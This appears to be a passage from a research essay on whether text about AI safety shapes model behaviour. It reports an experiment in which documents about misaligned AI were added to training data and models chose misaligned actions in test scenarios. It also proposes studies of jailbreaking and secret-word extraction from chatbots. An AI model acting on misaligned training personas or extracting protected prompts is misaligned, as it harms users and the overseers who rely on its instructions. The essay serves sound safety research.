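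The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. Another AI model had written the scenarios from published material on AI safety. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated added documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to situations the added documents did not cover.

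| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, so training text about AI seems to affect how models behave. Adding more text about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, which disappeared in situations the documents did not cover. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the results of 45% and 51% may also mean that these small models had only a weak preference either way.

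Commercial developers train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did the same and instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples still did better than the one trained on ordinary text, making misaligned choices 9% of the time against 34%. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. However, when they added such documents only near the end of the initial training, they found lasting increases in misalignment.

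One proposed explanation for effects like these is that a model learns many characters from its early training text, and later training selects one and refines it into the assistant that users meet. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attributes this explanation to Marks and colleagues.

*Social Priors* (2026) found a related effect from descriptions of the people who use AI. It further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on accounts of four imaginary worlds that differed in how AI users behaved. Each copy came to endorse the account it was trained on. The copies trained on the account of antisocial users received the lowest average rating for alignment, although scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed broadly similar. The experiment did not test safety guidance, but it used a larger model and makes it more plausible that descriptive text can shift a model's behaviour.

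The experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best evidence we have on AI models as readers, but it has clear limits. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and in the test scenarios they chose between two written answers rather than carrying out actions. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their filter also removed fiction, news and ordinary discussion along with technical documents, so the improvement from 45% to 31% cannot be attributed to removing safety guidance in particular.

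Quantity matters too. The artificial documents added to the main stage of training came to about 5 billion *tokens* (the word fragments that models process), equivalent to more than 80,000 long guidelines if each had 60,000 tokens. One more document from a standards body is unlikely to have a measurable effect by this route, though Tice and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed amount of text could influence a much larger model.

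If the effect is real, it fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard whenever the text is true, even though no human reader misuses it. Including good examples would be a better response than removing warnings, which the results do not favour. Many of the most effective documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action and rejected it. A publisher writing about deception by AI models could describe what a well-behaved model would do in the same situation, which would also help human readers.

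### Studies that could settle more

Researchers could learn whether STREAM works by scoring model reports from before and after August 2025. A rise in scores would not be enough evidence, because developers may have been disclosing more anyway. Researchers could also adapt the criteria to score the cyber sections of the same reports, which STREAM does not cover, and compare the two changes. Suppose the share of criteria met rose from 40% to 60% for biology and from 40% to 55% for cyber. The 15-point rise common to both probably had other causes, so STREAM might explain about 5 points of the rise for biology. That estimate could be too low if developers also applied STREAM's advice to cyber tests.

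*Frontier Lag* registered its predictions in advance and stated what result would prove them wrong. Researchers could use the same method to track the use of NIST's guidelines on a large scale. They could separate documents that merely cite a guideline from those that report following a specific practice it recommends, such as estimating the gap between what an evaluator and an attacker can elicit from a model. They should also check whether the organisation behind each document already followed the practice before the guideline came out.

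Publishers' own access records are also evidence of who uses their guidance. If NIST counted downloads of each appendix separately, it could see whether anyone opens the most sensitive one. The counts would be hard to interpret because they would include students, journalists and automated programs, and requests made by an AI assistant would not identify the user. Low counts could still show that small developers rarely open a detailed appendix, which would weaken the main argument for publishing it. Requiring readers to register would give better data but might deter the readers the guidance is meant to help.

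The most useful study would compare general and detailed guidance directly. Researchers could set up a chatbot that protects a harmless secret word and ask volunteers to extract it. One group would receive no guidance, another a general explanation of jailbreaks, and a third the same explanation with worked examples. All would have the same internet access and AI assistants. Other volunteers, divided in the same way, would try to configure the chatbot to keep the word secret. Researchers could then measure how much the extra detail helps attackers and defenders.

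If 30% of attackers succeed with general guidance, such a study would need about 350 people in each group to have the standard 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, or about 90 in each group to detect a rise to 50%. Recruiting that many people is realistic for a task they can do at home in an hour, but not for weeks of laboratory work.

A harmless task cannot reproduce a criminal's motivation or patience, and the result would apply to jailbreaks far better than to biology. The result might also go out of date with the next generation of models. Repeating the study each year would show whether AI assistants are helping people with only the general text catch up to those with the worked examples. If they do catch up, withholding the examples would no longer protect much.

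The same defenders could also judge whether the advice applies to several other systems, including some it does not cover. Their answers would show whether worked examples reduce or increase misapplication.

For AI models, the obvious next experiment is to replace the invented stories with real safety guidance. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of advanced chip time, but they also found large effects from adding text only in a final stage of about 1 billion tokens. Researchers could start from one existing model and repeat that stage several times each with guidance, other technical writing and good examples. The repeats would show how much the results vary by chance, which a single run of each version cannot show.
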